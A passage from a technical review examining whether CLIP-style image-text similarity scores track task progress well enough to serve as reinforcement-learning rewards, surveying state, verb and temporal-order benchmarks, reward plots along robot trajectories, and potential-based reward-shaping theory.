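The 10% baseline makes the state scores look better than they are. The dataset has 96 states for 44 objects, a little over two each, so an encoder that recognized the object and guessed its state would score around 40%. The wrong answers in the harder version include phrases like "chocolate that is not melted" for a photo of melted chocolate. Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP ignores "not", so part of the drop in the last column probably comes from negation and has little to do with recognizing the state in the image.

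Newer encoders did better. On 1,736 frames with hand-checked labels, SigLIP chose the right state 79.1% of the time, against 65.5% for CLIP, and 57.2% against 46.3% in the harder version. Cropping the frame to the object did not help CLIP, which scored 64.2% on the crops. Cropping makes the object larger in the encoder's input, so small object size was probably not the main problem here. It could still be the main problem for *Reward-Zero*'s 7-pixel peg.

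Many of these states are easy to name and ordinary enough to caption. If encoders have trouble telling them apart, the claim that CLIP-style scores can at least identify finished tasks needs to be qualified. The score may depend on the kind of scene in which a finished task usually appears, and much less on whether the bacon in it is raw or fried.

Degrees of a state are even harder to tell apart. *STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) tested generative vision-language models on 404 pairs of frames from first-person video, with descriptions such as "a slightly opened door" and "a fully opened door". The models had to match each frame to its description, match each description to its frame, and identify what had changed. Guessing would get all of this right for 1.56% of the pairs. The best model, GPT-4o, did so for 10.89%, and for only 3.18% of the pairs whose frames differed slightly.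 The test did not include contrastive encoders, and current models are several generations newer than those tested.

The same study offers evidence that the models often encoded the difference between the frames. Most errors came from giving both frames the same answer. When the researchers instead assigned the label to whichever frame the model scored as more likely to fit it, they got 73.8% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward also compares images under the same description, so it needs only this relative judgment. A similar result for a contrastive encoder would suggest that the image vector contains more information about progress than the similarity score reflects.

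*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) is the most demanding test of contrastive encoders so far. It uses image generators to change one thing in a realistic scene, such as the color of a tin, the number of objects or the state of one of them. On average 8% of pixels change, compared with 97% in earlier tests of this kind, where encoders could succeed by noticing other differences between the two images. Each of the 1,776 items has two images and two captions. An encoder passes in one direction if each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other, and in the opposite direction if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other. Chance is 25% in either direction and 16.7% for both together, and all 22 encoders scored at or below chance.

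Scores below chance can arise when one of the two images scores slightly higher with every caption, as hubs do. The encoder then fails the item, however well it otherwise separates the captions. If such offsets are larger than the effect of the edit, the encoder fails nearly every item. In a reward, the offset would also outweigh a small step of progress. But the result pools 16 kinds of edit, and only 146 of the items change an object's state. Each item also compares only two states, so the result can't show whether a score rises over a series of stages.

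### Verbs and word order

Encoders do better with verbs than the early tests suggested. *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) introduced SVO-Probes, which pairs a sentence with two images, one that matches it and one that differs only in the subject, the verb or the object. The 421 verbs come from simple captions made to resemble Conceptual Captions, a common training set. The models at the time processed image and sentence together and judged each image-sentence pair separately as a match or a mismatch. *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) reports that one such model averaged about 46% accuracy, below chance.

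*Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions* (2025) reused the images but ranked the two by cosine similarity, as a reward would. Both of its models scored well above chance. Ranking removes one source of error, since a model that rejects too many matches can still rank the right image higher. These results are consistent with the strong action recognition that Radford and colleagues found in CLIP. Captions contain many verbs, and an encoder can often infer the verb from a pose or a tool. Encoders may therefore recognize "opening a drawer" fairly well, even though they cannot detect how far the drawer has moved.

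To test sensitivity to word order, *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced ARO, a benchmark in which a model must pick the correct caption over four scrambled versions of it, so chance is 20%. But scrambled captions often read as nonsense, and *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that language models can do well on ARO without the image. So a high score may only mean that the model recognizes ordinary English.

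Winoground avoids that problem by pairing two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order. Even recent encoders do poorly on it. *Beyond Image-Text Pairs* (2026) reports that a version of SigLIP matched both captions and both images correctly on 3.75% of items, where chance is 16.7%. A reward usually compares many images with one fixed sentence, so errors about word order matter mainly when objects could swap roles, as in "put the red block on the blue block".

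A designer who wants a graded reward from "slightly open", "half open" and "fully open" needs the text encoder to put such phrases in order. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) compared the text vectors of quantity words with those of "fewer" and "more". The similarity didn't rise or fall gradually with the quantity, and "zero" was the word closest to both. This result is discouraging for graded rewards, though the test involved no images.

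### Forward and reversed video

Video encoders receive several frames, so they could in principle tell opening from closing, but standard tests rarely require them to. In *Reversed in Time*, Du, Liu and Jin (2024) note that encoders pretrained on still images did about as well as video encoders on the usual tests of finding a video from its caption. They built a benchmark of 21,000 videos designed to make time matter.

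*Paxion* (Wang, Blume and colleagues, 2023) introduces ActionBench, which tests the direction of time more directly. In one task, the encoder must match a caption to the original clip rather than the same clip played backward. In another, it must match a clip to its caption rather than a version with the opposite verb, such as "book rising" for "book falling". A control task replaces the object instead of the verb. Chance is 50% on all three tasks. On reversed clips, the three encoders scored between 46% and 55%, while people scored 78% on one set of videos and 90% on the other. The encoders did much better on the control task, so unfamiliar footage can't explain the whole failure.

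*Test of Time* (Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek, 2023) kept the clips running forward and changed the order of events. Its videos show one colored shape appearing and then another, and the captions differ only in which comes first. Seven video-language models scored between 42% and 52%, where chance is again 50%. Most of them scored well on clips with a single shape, so they could recognize the shapes and colors. CLIP4Clip was at chance on that control too, so its score on the order test is only weak evidence that it can't tell order.

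More recent results suggest that newer models still have this problem. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) compared V-JEPA 2, which learned to predict hidden parts of videos from the rest, with VideoPrism, whose training includes matching videos with text. They kept both encoders fixed and trained the same small classifier on top of each. Then they played clips backward and checked whether the predicted action changed to its opposite, for instance from pushing to pulling. Their measure combines how often this happened with how far the vector moved, and V-JEPA 2 scored about nine times as high as VideoPrism. VideoPrism's predictions changed often, but seldom to the opposite action.

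The difference also mattered for control. With identical planning software, V-JEPA 2 opened drawers and closed doors in Meta-World almost every time, while VideoPrism failed most attempts. The experiment did not use similarity to a sentence as a reward, and the two encoders learned from different videos, but it shows that an encoder can represent the direction of time without any captions. A training task that depended on time might therefore have been enough for VideoPrism, even without text about time.

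Generative models have a similar weakness. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) found in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* that these models struggle with the direction of time. They improved the models with a training reward for interpreting forward and reversed clips differently.

### Experiments that changed the training

CLIP models often score better on concepts that captions describe more often. In the study by Kamath and colleagues, 1.7% of LAION captions really described a number of objects, far more than described time, and CLIP models were well above chance at counting. On a test of whether an image came before or after an event, they scored between 51.5% and 59% (chance is 50%). More data and larger models didn't improve these scores. These results don't show that caption frequency caused the difference, because the counting images came from the same collection that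 the models had trained on, and counting may simply be easier.

The same researchers ran one small experiment on the data. They continued training LLaVA-1.5, a generative model, on two sets of about 26,000 examples, one in which 6.9% of the examples involved counting and one in which 39% did. Counting accuracy was 49.8% before the extra training, 50.7% after the first set and 54.4% after the second, so training on more counting examples improved counting by a few points. The experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for progress, or for a contrastive encoder.

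In a larger experiment with ActionBench, Wang, Blume and colleagues attached a small trainable module to each frozen contrastive encoder and trained it on clips with detailed descriptions of actions. One version used the ordinary contrastive loss, and another also used reversed clips and captions with the opposite verb as wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy over the verb and reversal tasks, on which people scored 89.0%.

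| Encoder | Before extra training (%) | Ordinary loss (%) | With opposite verbs and reversed clips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 51.3 | 67.7 | 85.9 |
| CLIP-ViP | 57.0 | 59.2 | 75.4 |
| Singularity-temporal | 48.9 | 55.3 | 73.5 |

Better descriptions alone helped InternVideo a good deal but hardly helped CLIP-ViP. Adding the closely matched wrong answers produced large gains for all three models. Bagad and colleagues give a likely reason. In an ordinary batch, the wrong captions mostly describe other scenes, so an encoder can find the right one from the objects alone. Learning about time would help it little, even if the caption mentions time. Kamath and colleagues make the same point about LAION, where words about time or position tend to follow words that already identify the image.

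An encoder can learn a difference from captions only if they mention it, but mentioning it may not be enough, because two stages of the same task almost never appear in the same training batch.

Experiments on still images support this. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) continued training SigLIP on images with detailed captions. Scores for matching attributes and relations to the right objects improved only marginally with SigLIP's usual loss, but much more when the training objective was changed and the captions were kept the same. *Long Story Short* (2025) found that SigLIP, without special training on long captions, did about as well on such tests as models that had it. Longer captions are therefore not the only way to get this ability, though SigLIP also differs from those models in its data and its loss.

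A change to the network can help CLIP distinguish details without helping it distinguish states. *DiffCLIP* (2025) trained CLIP and a variant with a different attention mechanism on the same 12 million image-text pairs, then compared them on MMVP-VLM, a set of image pairs that the original CLIP tends to confuse. The variant was 5.7% more accurate on average and matched or beat CLIP in every category except "state and condition". This may be because the captions don't distinguish states, which a better network might do little to fix. But each category has only 15 image pairs, according to *un²CLIP* (2025), so one or two pairs could account for the exception.

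Other groups have changed the data and the loss together. In *VITRIX-CLIPIN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on images before and after an edit, and used each image's caption as a wrong answer for the other. They also added long captions, and report substantial gains on MMVP. *Beyond Image-Text Pairs* trained SigLIP to match a change in an image with the corresponding change in its caption, which raised the Winoground score from 3.75% to 7.25%, still below chance. Neither result shows how much the new captions contributed by themselves.

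STATUS Train, which Ukai and colleagues released with their benchmark, is the closest anyone has come to training on half-finished states. For each action in a set of first-person videos, GPT-4o described 11 frames in order. If someone opened a cabinet, for instance, the descriptions might go from "closed cabinet" through "partially open cabinet" to "fully open cabinet". This produced 13 million descriptions of states and changes. After training on them, the generative model Qwen2.5-VL chose the right description for a single frame 63.5% of the time, up from 46.5%. But it got everything right on only 7.18% of pairs, up from 5.45%, and on only 2.55% of pairs whose frames differed slightly, up from 1.91%.

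The small gain could mean that descriptions of intermediate states are not enough. It could also reflect the quality of the descriptions, since GPT-4o wrote them and itself did poorly on the benchmark. Another possible reason is the light training, which made a single pass and adjusted only a small number of added parameters. Qwen2.5-VL is also not a contrastive encoder. A direct test of the caption explanation would have to train a contrastive encoder on captions with more half-finished states without changing its images or loss, and none of these experiments did so.

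## Scores plotted over states and whole attempts

Researchers can check a CLIP-style reward without training an agent by computing it for states whose progress is already known and plotting the result. The learning algorithm then doesn't affect the curve. Most published plots cover a single task or only a few attempts.

### One variable at a time

Rocamonde and colleagues plotted CLIP's score in two classic control problems where a single number describes how near the agent is to its goal. That number is the pole's angle in CartPole and the car's horizontal position in MountainCar, where the car has to reach a flag at the top of a hill.

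In CartPole, the score is highest when the pole is upright, and it is well shaped around that point. In MountainCar, the highest score is also in roughly the right place, but the curve leading up to it is poorly shaped, and the researchers thought an agent might have trouble learning from it. Goal-baseline regularization alone did not fix this. When the researchers also gave the hill and the car more realistic textures, the curve became well shaped, and at higher regularization strengths it resembled the slope of the hill.

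This is some of the best evidence that unrealistic images are to blame, because the car's positions, the sentence and the encoder were the same in both versions. If the encoder were too weak to register the car's position, or hadn't learned to from captions, a new surface on the hill shouldn't have produced a usable slope in the scores.

But CartPole's pictures, which show a brown pole on a black cart, are just as artificial, and they needed no textures. Besides adding realism, the textures in MountainCar made the picture look more like a mountain, which the task sentence mentions. Part of the improvement may come from this closer match to the sentence.

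Position is an imperfect measure of progress in MountainCar. The engine is too weak to take the car straight up the hill, so the car first has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Even a score that tracked the car's position perfectly would fall while it backed up.

For the kneeling humanoid, a person labeled frames as kneeling or not kneeling, and the researchers compared CLIP's scores for the two groups. The groups were further apart with larger models. They summarized this as a distance between the score and the labels, which for a yes-or-no goal comes to

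$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and label. A small distance means that the score identifies the finished posture well. But the measure counts against a score that tracks progress. A score that rose steadily as the figure sank to its knees would vary among the unfinished frames, which lowers $\rho$, so it would do worse than a score that stayed flat and jumped at the end.

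### Flat, noisy and early scores

A score can be a poor guide to progress in three ways, which papers often fail to distinguish. A flat score hardly changes until the task is nearly finished. A noisy score goes up and down for reasons unrelated to the task, by amounts that are large compared with its total rise. An early score rises most of the way before most of the work is done, as in the hypothetical example of the drawer that people call "open" as soon as they see a gap.

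The difference matters for the caption explanation. Captioners' habits can make even an ideal score flat or early, but they don't directly predict noise.

A plot can distinguish these faults only if it shows a measure of true progress and keeps the score in its original units. Many plots rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1, which makes a tiny fluctuation look as large as a real rise.

### Expert attempts in simulators

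Zhou and colleagues computed CLIP's score along one expert trajectory in Meta-World, in which the arm presses a button from above. The score oscillated and often dropped as the arm approached the goal. The same plot shows the adapted scores of Fu and colleagues and of LIV, which stay below zero. Zhou and colleagues take the negative scores as a sign that images and text are poorly aligned, but, as with the modality gap, a constant shift is not evidence about progress.

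They also give a mathematical reason why a cosine can fall while the agent advances. In simplified form, split the image vector into a part of length $a$ that points along the sentence vector and a part of length $b$ at right angles to it. Then

$$\cos = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}.$$

Progress may raise $a$, but the cosine falls if something else in the picture raises $b$ by a larger percentage. Starting from a cosine of 0.25, a 1% rise in $a$ together with a 2% rise in $b$ lowers it to 0.248. This drop is nearly as large as the invented drawer's gain in score from opening halfway under the first habit. The score can therefore fall despite progress, but this may not be what caused the drop in the plot.

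Two other diagnostics cover several tasks at once. The first is a two-dimensional map of image vectors from five tasks, each filmed by three cameras, with similar vectors placed close together. The images cluster by camera rather than by task. This is less of a problem for a reward than it looks, because a fixed camera affects the vectors in much the same way in every frame, and the map doesn't show how the images compare with a sentence.

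The second is a table of similarities between images from five tasks and the five instructions. Each image should score highest with its own instruction, which would make the diagonal stand out, but with the original CLIP the diagonal is weak. This casts doubt on whether the score can even identify the right task. It is little evidence about progress, since the score for a drawer instruction could rise steadily as the drawer opens and still be higher for a picture of a window.

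In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) provide a better check on progress. On three Meta-World tasks, they measured how far a drawer had come out, how close a soccer ball was to the goal, and how close a cube was to a hole. For each task, they plotted the scores of CLIP and BLIP-2, another pretrained image-text model, along one expert trajectory. They call both models' scores "generally noisy".

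CLIP's scores were noisy even under favorable conditions. The researchers made the robot transparent so that its arm wouldn't block the object, and adjusted the camera so that the object was clearly visible near the center. The goals also described end states, such as "The drawer is opened." The robot's appearance, a badly placed camera and goals worded as commands therefore can't explain the noise. But the researchers scaled the progress measure and their own learned rewards to run from 0 to 1. If they also scaled CLIP's scores this way, a nearly flat score would look noisy.

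The same study found these faults in rewards from generative models as well as contrastive encoders. Wang, Sun and colleagues trained their own reward on a generative model's judgments of which of two pictures was closer to the goal. It followed progress better than CLIP's score did, but it was also noisy, with many small dips even after averaging over three training runs. The clearest flat curve came from a reward trained on a generative model's ratings of each picture from 0 to 1. For the drawer task, the model seems to have rated most pictures 0, and the reward stayed at zero throughout.

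Some plots are more favorable to CLIP-style scores. *Preference VLM* (2025) shows one expert trajectory on which the score reflects some but not all of the progress. *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* (2023) plots the score of an unmodified CLIP in CoinRun, a platform game, and in two types of maze. The score rises overall as the player approaches the goal, but less smoothly in the intermediate stages than after fine-tuning. The graphics are cartoonish, so unrealistic pictures again did not ruin the score. In CoinRun, however, the view scrolls with the player and the coin appears only near the end, so the score may rise simply because the coin has come into view.

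### Real footage

CLIP's score would rise steadily on real video if simulated images were the only problem. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on recordings of people and robots doing household tasks. The LIV model started from CLIP's weights and was trained further on 90,000 clips from kitchen videos, using two losses. CLIP's loss applied only to the last frame of each clip and its description, while the other loss, which concerned closeness to the goal, used only images.

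The resulting scores rose fairly steadily on new videos, including videos of robots, which didn't appear in the kitchen clips. In plots for the original CLIP, this pattern was "largely absent", so real footage was not enough to make CLIP's score rise this way. The two encoders had the same architecture and looked at one frame at a time, but their training differed. A steadier score on these videos therefore didn't require a larger network or several frames. Text about unfinished states can't explain the improvement, because training paired the descriptions only with the last frames. The plots show selected examples, and the paper also includes some failures.

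One of these plots shows that a dip in the score can be correct. In a video of a robot putting a hat on a bottle, LIV's score got worse midway through, when the robot lifted the hat higher than it needed to. Without a separate measure of progress, one could easily have mistaken this dip for noise.

In a simulated kitchen, Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned LIV further in two ways and plotted the scores averaged over five tasks, with one demonstration per task. CLIP's loss, which used only the last frames and their descriptions, matched the end state to the sentence almost perfectly but left the scores of earlier frames uneven. Fine-tuning on the same demonstrations with the combined loss made the scores rise in a nearly straight line. The CLIP result is close to what the caption explanation predicts, since only the end states had captions. But Ma and colleagues did not caption the middle frames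 for comparison, and they plotted the same demonstrations they had used for fine-tuning.

### Correlation with time

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons. It uses five expert demonstrations of each of 17 Meta-World tasks and measures how strongly each reward correlates with time. The comparison includes LIV, RoboCLIP and a version of LIV fine-tuned on 20 other Meta-World tasks, but not the original CLIP. It also includes GVL, which prompts the generative model Gemini to estimate the progress in shuffled frames; VLC, which learned to score later frames higher than earlier ones; and the ReWiND model, which learned to predict how much of a video has gone by.

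They also checked how well each reward ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts by partly trained agents, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (perfect order).

| Reward | Correlation with time, simulation | Order of failed to successful attempts | Correlation with time, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIV | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.22 |
| RoboCLIP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.18 |
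| GVL | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| VLC | 0.64 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| ReWiND | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

RoboCLIP's published reward comes only at the last step, so its row in effect tests S3D on unfinished attempts. There is no sign that S3D's training on narration or its use of 32 frames helped, even on recordings of a real robot. This doesn't rule out captions or missing motion as causes of poor scores, because those recordings also look very different from the how-to videos S3D learned from.

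LIV did somewhat better on real recordings than in simulation, which is consistent with artificial images being partly responsible for its poor performance. But the robot, cameras and tasks also differed, and 0.22 is still a weak correlation.

A correlation can't tell a flat score from an early one. Suppose that a score is constant except for a single jump, after a fraction $a$ of the attempt. Its correlation with time is then

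$$r = \sqrt{3a(1-a)}.$$

A score that jumps after 90% of the time has passed gets 0.52, and one that jumps after 20% gets 0.69. Both values are in the same range as those of VLC and GVL, even though neither score gives the agent any information about the rest of the task.

By the same formula, a score that stayed flat and then peaked for the last tenth of the attempt would get about 0.5. The values for LIV and RoboCLIP in simulation are far below that, at −0.03 and 0.01, so on average these two do not show a clear peak at the finish. They could still have peaks that are very brief or hidden by noise, or positive correlations on some tasks could cancel negative ones on others.

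Elapsed time roughly matches progress in the demonstrations, because they come from an efficient scripted planner, but not in attempts by partly trained agents. VLC, for example, had one of the highest correlations on expert demonstrations but tended to rank failed attempts above successful ones. A reward model whose scores rise along an expert trajectory may have learned to score later frames higher without learning what success looks like, and a plot of expert behavior can't rule this out.

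### Reward-Zero and its 18 transitions

*Reward-Zero*, by Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, tests whether scores put the stages of a task in order. The benchmark has six successful attempts at five simulated tasks, with the drawer task appearing twice. Each attempt has four frames, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. The six attempts therefore contain 18 transitions between consecutive frames, and a good score should rise in all of them.

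Their score has a term that plain CLIP lacks:

$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\,\cos\big(u(s), v\big) - 0.3\,\cos\big(u(s), u(s_0)\big)$$

Here $s_0$ is the first frame of the attempt, and the other symbols are the same as in VLM-RM's reward. The second term penalizes an image for looking like the first frame. This similarity starts at 1, its maximum, so any visible change lowers it and raises the score, even if the change is unrelated to the task. For example, a robot waving its arm next to a closed drawer would gain from this term.

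The score rose in 13 of the 18 transitions. For comparison, the generative model Qwen2.5-VL-3B described each frame, and a text encoder compared the description with the goal. This method got 12 of 18 transitions right with each of two prompts, but none with a third. The third prompt failed because it included "No actions completed" as a safe answer, and the model gave that answer for every frame.

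A difference of one transition in 18 is too small to rank the two methods. If each transition were decided by a coin toss, 13 or more would be correct about 5% of the time, and 12 or more about 12%. For 13 correct out of 18, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 49% to 87%. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the transitions as independent when they come from only six attempts.

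It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the sentence. A transition counts as correct if its reward is above 0.001. If the reward is the change in score, the penalty alone can push the first transition of each attempt above that threshold, as long as the image's similarity to the first frame drops by 0.0034 and the sentence term doesn't fall. That could account for 6 of the 18 transitions, and for the score rising from the first frame to the last in all six attempts. A run without the penalty would show how much the sentence contributes, but the results table doesn't include one.

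The score rose at every stage in only two of the six attempts. The paper describes scores as rising reliably for the drawer and a walking robot, but these account for three attempts, so the score must have dipped in at least one of them. Scores changed less for inserting a peg and stacking a cube, so they were closer to flat than noisy.

### Which fault each plot shows

| Score and setting | Tasks and attempts | Result |
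|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CartPole | One range of pole angles | Good slope and correct peak |
| CLIP, plain MountainCar | One range of positions | Poor slope, roughly correct peak |
| CLIP, button press | One task, one expert attempt | Noisy, with drops near the goal |
| CLIP and BLIP-2, Meta-World objects | Three tasks, one expert attempt each | Noisy, possibly also flat |
| CLIP, CoinRun and mazes | Three types of game, selected attempts | Overall rise, uneven in the middle |
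| CLIP, real household videos | Selected videos | No steady rise |
| LIV and S3D, Meta-World | 17 tasks, five expert attempts each | No average trend |
| CLIP with first-frame penalty | Five tasks, six attempts, four frames each | Higher at the end, uneven on the way |

Noise is the best documented of the three faults. No plot clearly shows an unmodified CLIP score that stays flat and then peaks at the finish, although rescaling the curves could hide this pattern. Evidence for an early rise is equally weak. The closest example is a modified score from Zhou and colleagues, which gave falsely high values in the first steps of a button press. They removed these values with a threshold.

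A single curve can't show whether a dip in the score is random variation, caused by something incidental such as a shadow, or a consistent scoring error that would recur at the same stage of every attempt. Plotting twenty attempts at the same task on the same axes would show which it is.

### Different views of the same state

None of these studies compared a usual and an unusual view of the same finished state, so the claim that scores peak at *canonical* end states remains untested. Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing it. They switched to a random camera every five steps along an expert trajectory, and CLIP's score changed sharply with each switch. This shows that the view affects the score, but the task was also advancing, and they didn't sort the views by how often people photograph things from each angle. Zhang, Luo and colleagues recorded each real demonstration from above and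 from the side, but reported only combined results.

An easy, direct test would be to render a fully open drawer and a half-open one from many angles, some common in photographs and some rare. If the scores for the open drawer fell at rare angles while those for the half-open one hardly changed, the peak would depend on the familiar view. If a common view of the half-open drawer scored higher than a rare view of the open one, the camera angle could affect the reward more than whether the robot had finished.

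## What a flat or noisy score does to a learning agent in theory

An agent can learn poorly from a reward even when that reward is highest in the right state. The agent learns only from states it has visited, so a high reward it has never received has no effect on its policy. It also maximizes the sum of its rewards over time, so it can collect more reward from a long stay in a slightly worse state than from a short stay in the best one.

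### Exploration on a flat score

Suppose a robot has to reach for a drawer handle, grip it and pull, and random movements get each stage right once in 50 tries. If the score rises only when the drawer opens, the robot needs about 125,000 attempts on average to see its first success. If the score rose clearly after each stage, and the robot mastered a stage as soon as it had seen the reward once, it would need about 150. Real agents need many repetitions of each stage, but every added stage multiplies the first number by 50 and adds only 50 to the second.

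A score that stays flat until the agent finishes the task is no better for exploration than a sparse reward. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states can keep the agent exploring, but the score still gives it no guidance before the finish.

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in terms of the policy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They model training as a random walk where the reward hardly varies, because there is almost no slope to follow. After $T$ steps of length one in random directions, the expected squared distance from the start is $T$, so travelling a distance $D$ takes about $D^2$ steps. If intermediate rewards divide the route into $k$ equal parts, each part takes about $(D/k)^2$ steps and the whole route takes about $D^2/k$.

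This probably understates the difficulty. $D^2$ is the time needed to get a distance $D$ away in any direction, and a policy network has so many parameters that almost every such walk ends far from the goal. The factor of $k$ is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much time intermediate rewards would save.

Noise makes the score rise and fall in ways unrelated to progress. If a score rises evenly by 0.03 over 100 steps, each step adds 0.0003. With independent errors of about 0.0013 per frame, the difference between two consecutive frames is typically off by 0.0018, six times the real change. Errors that vary from one attempt to the next average out with enough data, but consistent errors remain. For example, if the arm's shadow raises the score by 0.01 in one position, the agent will learn to move the arm there.

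### Staying near the goal

CLIP's cosines are well above zero even for pictures that don't match the sentence, and this constant offset can make it profitable never to finish. Suppose that the score is 0.24 while a gripper hovers next to a drawer and 0.27 once the drawer is open, with a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99. Hovering forever earns

$$\frac{0.24}{1-0.99} = 24.$$

If success ends the episode, a robot that opens the drawer after 100 steps earns

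$$0.24\cdot\frac{1-0.99^{100}}{1-0.99} + 0.27\cdot 0.99^{100} \approx 15.3,$$

so hovering wins, although the open drawer has the higher score. If the episode continues after success, the robot collects 0.27 at every later step and its total is about 25.1. Finishing is then better, but by less than 5%. An agent that estimates future reward with errors of a few percent could easily miss the difference.

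A drawer task that ends on success is a harder case than the humanoid task of Rocamonde and colleagues, because the humanoid's episodes continued after it reached the posture.

Adding a task reward helps only if the score's weight is small. If success earns 1 and the score has weight $\rho$, hovering forever is worth $24\rho$ and finishing at the next step is worth $1 + 0.27\rho$. Finishing is better only if $\rho$ is below about 0.042, however many steps the robot needs first. At a discount of 0.999, the limit falls to 0.004. *LaGEA* (2025), which adds a vision-language signal to a sparse reward, warns that the dense signal can overpower the task reward, and reduces its weight as the agent improves. Fu and colleagues saw an agent trained on the score settle close to a window without touching its handle, though inaccurate scores alone could also cause that.

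Subtracting 0.24 from the score would remove the incentive to hover, because hovering would then earn nothing. But the right number to subtract depends on the task, the camera and the wording. If it is too large, the agent gets a negative reward at every step, which gives it an incentive to end the episode early, even by failing.

### Paying for changes in the score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance without changing which policy is best. Each state $s$ gets a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the task reward plus

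$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

A CLIP-style score can serve as $\Phi$, in which case the agent receives the discounted change in the score. The alternative is to give the agent the score itself at every step, which *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls direct-reward shaping.

To see why the best policy stays the same, add up these extra rewards over an episode of $N$ steps, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does:

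$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials in between cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The agent doesn't choose where the episode starts, so it can't affect $\Phi(s_0)$. If the final state's potential is zero, its term disappears, and every policy's return changes by the same amount. In an episode that never ends, that term shrinks to zero anyway.

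The potential must be zero in the final state, a condition that is easy to overlook. Grześ gives an example with two states that end the episode. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Unless the program sets both potentials to zero, the agent gets a higher return from the state with no reward for any discount factor above 10/99. With a CLIP score as the potential, the program has to replace the last frame's score with zero, including when it stops an episode because time has run out.

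The cancellation also stops the agent from earning reward by going in circles. Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every step, gets 100 at the goal and receives a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one back earn $(-1+3)-1 = 1$, so without discounting, going back and forth forever beats reaching the goal. The slides also quote a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle circled its starting point because moving toward the goal earned a reward and moving away brought no penalty.

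With the drawer's score as the potential, going from 0.24 to 0.27 and back earns −0.0048, the same as standing still at 0.24 for two steps. The next table compares four rewards for the hovering robot. All four give 1 for success, the score has a weight of 1, and success ends the episode.

| Added to the task reward | Hovering forever | Finishing after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.37 |
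| The score itself | 24 | 15.7 |
| The change in score, without the discount | 0 | 0.38 |
| The discounted change, with zero at the end | −0.24 | 0.13 |

In the last row, finishing is ahead by 0.37, the same as with no added reward. A larger weight on the score would lower both numbers equally.

Using the undiscounted change as the reward can alter which policy is best. The trip from 0.24 to 0.27 and back now earns $0.03 - 0.99\cdot 0.03 = 0.0003$, a small net gain. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) calls this problem the "Semantic Trap". It proves that maximizing the undiscounted change amounts to maximizing the progress accumulated over time, and concludes that the agent will reach a high-progress state and stay there instead of finishing. That conclusion is too strong, because standing still earns nothing and, in the hovering example, finishing still earns more. The proof assumes the episode never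 ends, so it omits the final-state term that rewards an agent for finishing.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of addition to the reward can make a bad policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment. Adding the raw score is safe only under certain conditions, such as a small enough weight or episodes that continue after success.

### Guidance that a potential cannot supply

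The guarantee applies to the best policy, not to how quickly the agent finds it. Where the score stays at 0.24, every action earns the same reward, $0.99\cdot 0.24 - 0.24 = -0.0024$, so the agent can't use the reward to choose between actions.

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward to expect from each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as adding the potential $\Phi(s)$ to the starting Q-values and leaving the reward alone. A flat potential therefore raises all the starting Q-values equally.

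Raising all the starting estimates equally can still affect exploration. If they are too high, the actions the agent tries turn out worse than expected, so it tries others. Wiewiora cites results that starting too low can make the search for a goal take exponentially long, while starting high keeps the time manageable in environments without randomness. An offset of 0.24 gives little of this benefit. If success earns a reward of 1, a state $d$ steps from the goal is worth about $0.99^d$, so 0.24 is too high only for states more than about 142 steps away. High estimates also encourage the agent to try new actions without guiding it toward the drawer.

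The offset also makes some real progress look like a mistake. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that with a positive potential, the added reward is negative whenever the improvement $\delta$ is too small:

$$\delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s)$$

At a score of 0.24, the threshold is about 0.0024. Even a steady rise of 0.03 over 100 steps, or 0.0003 per step, would earn a negative reward at every step. Standing still would earn slightly less, so the comparison between actions is still correct. But an agent whose estimates start at zero would receive less than it estimated for making progress, and may switch to an action it hasn't tried. Subtracting a constant from the potential of every state except the final one fixes this without changing the order of the states. If the raw score were the reward,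 the choice of constant could change the best policy, but here it affects only the speed of learning.

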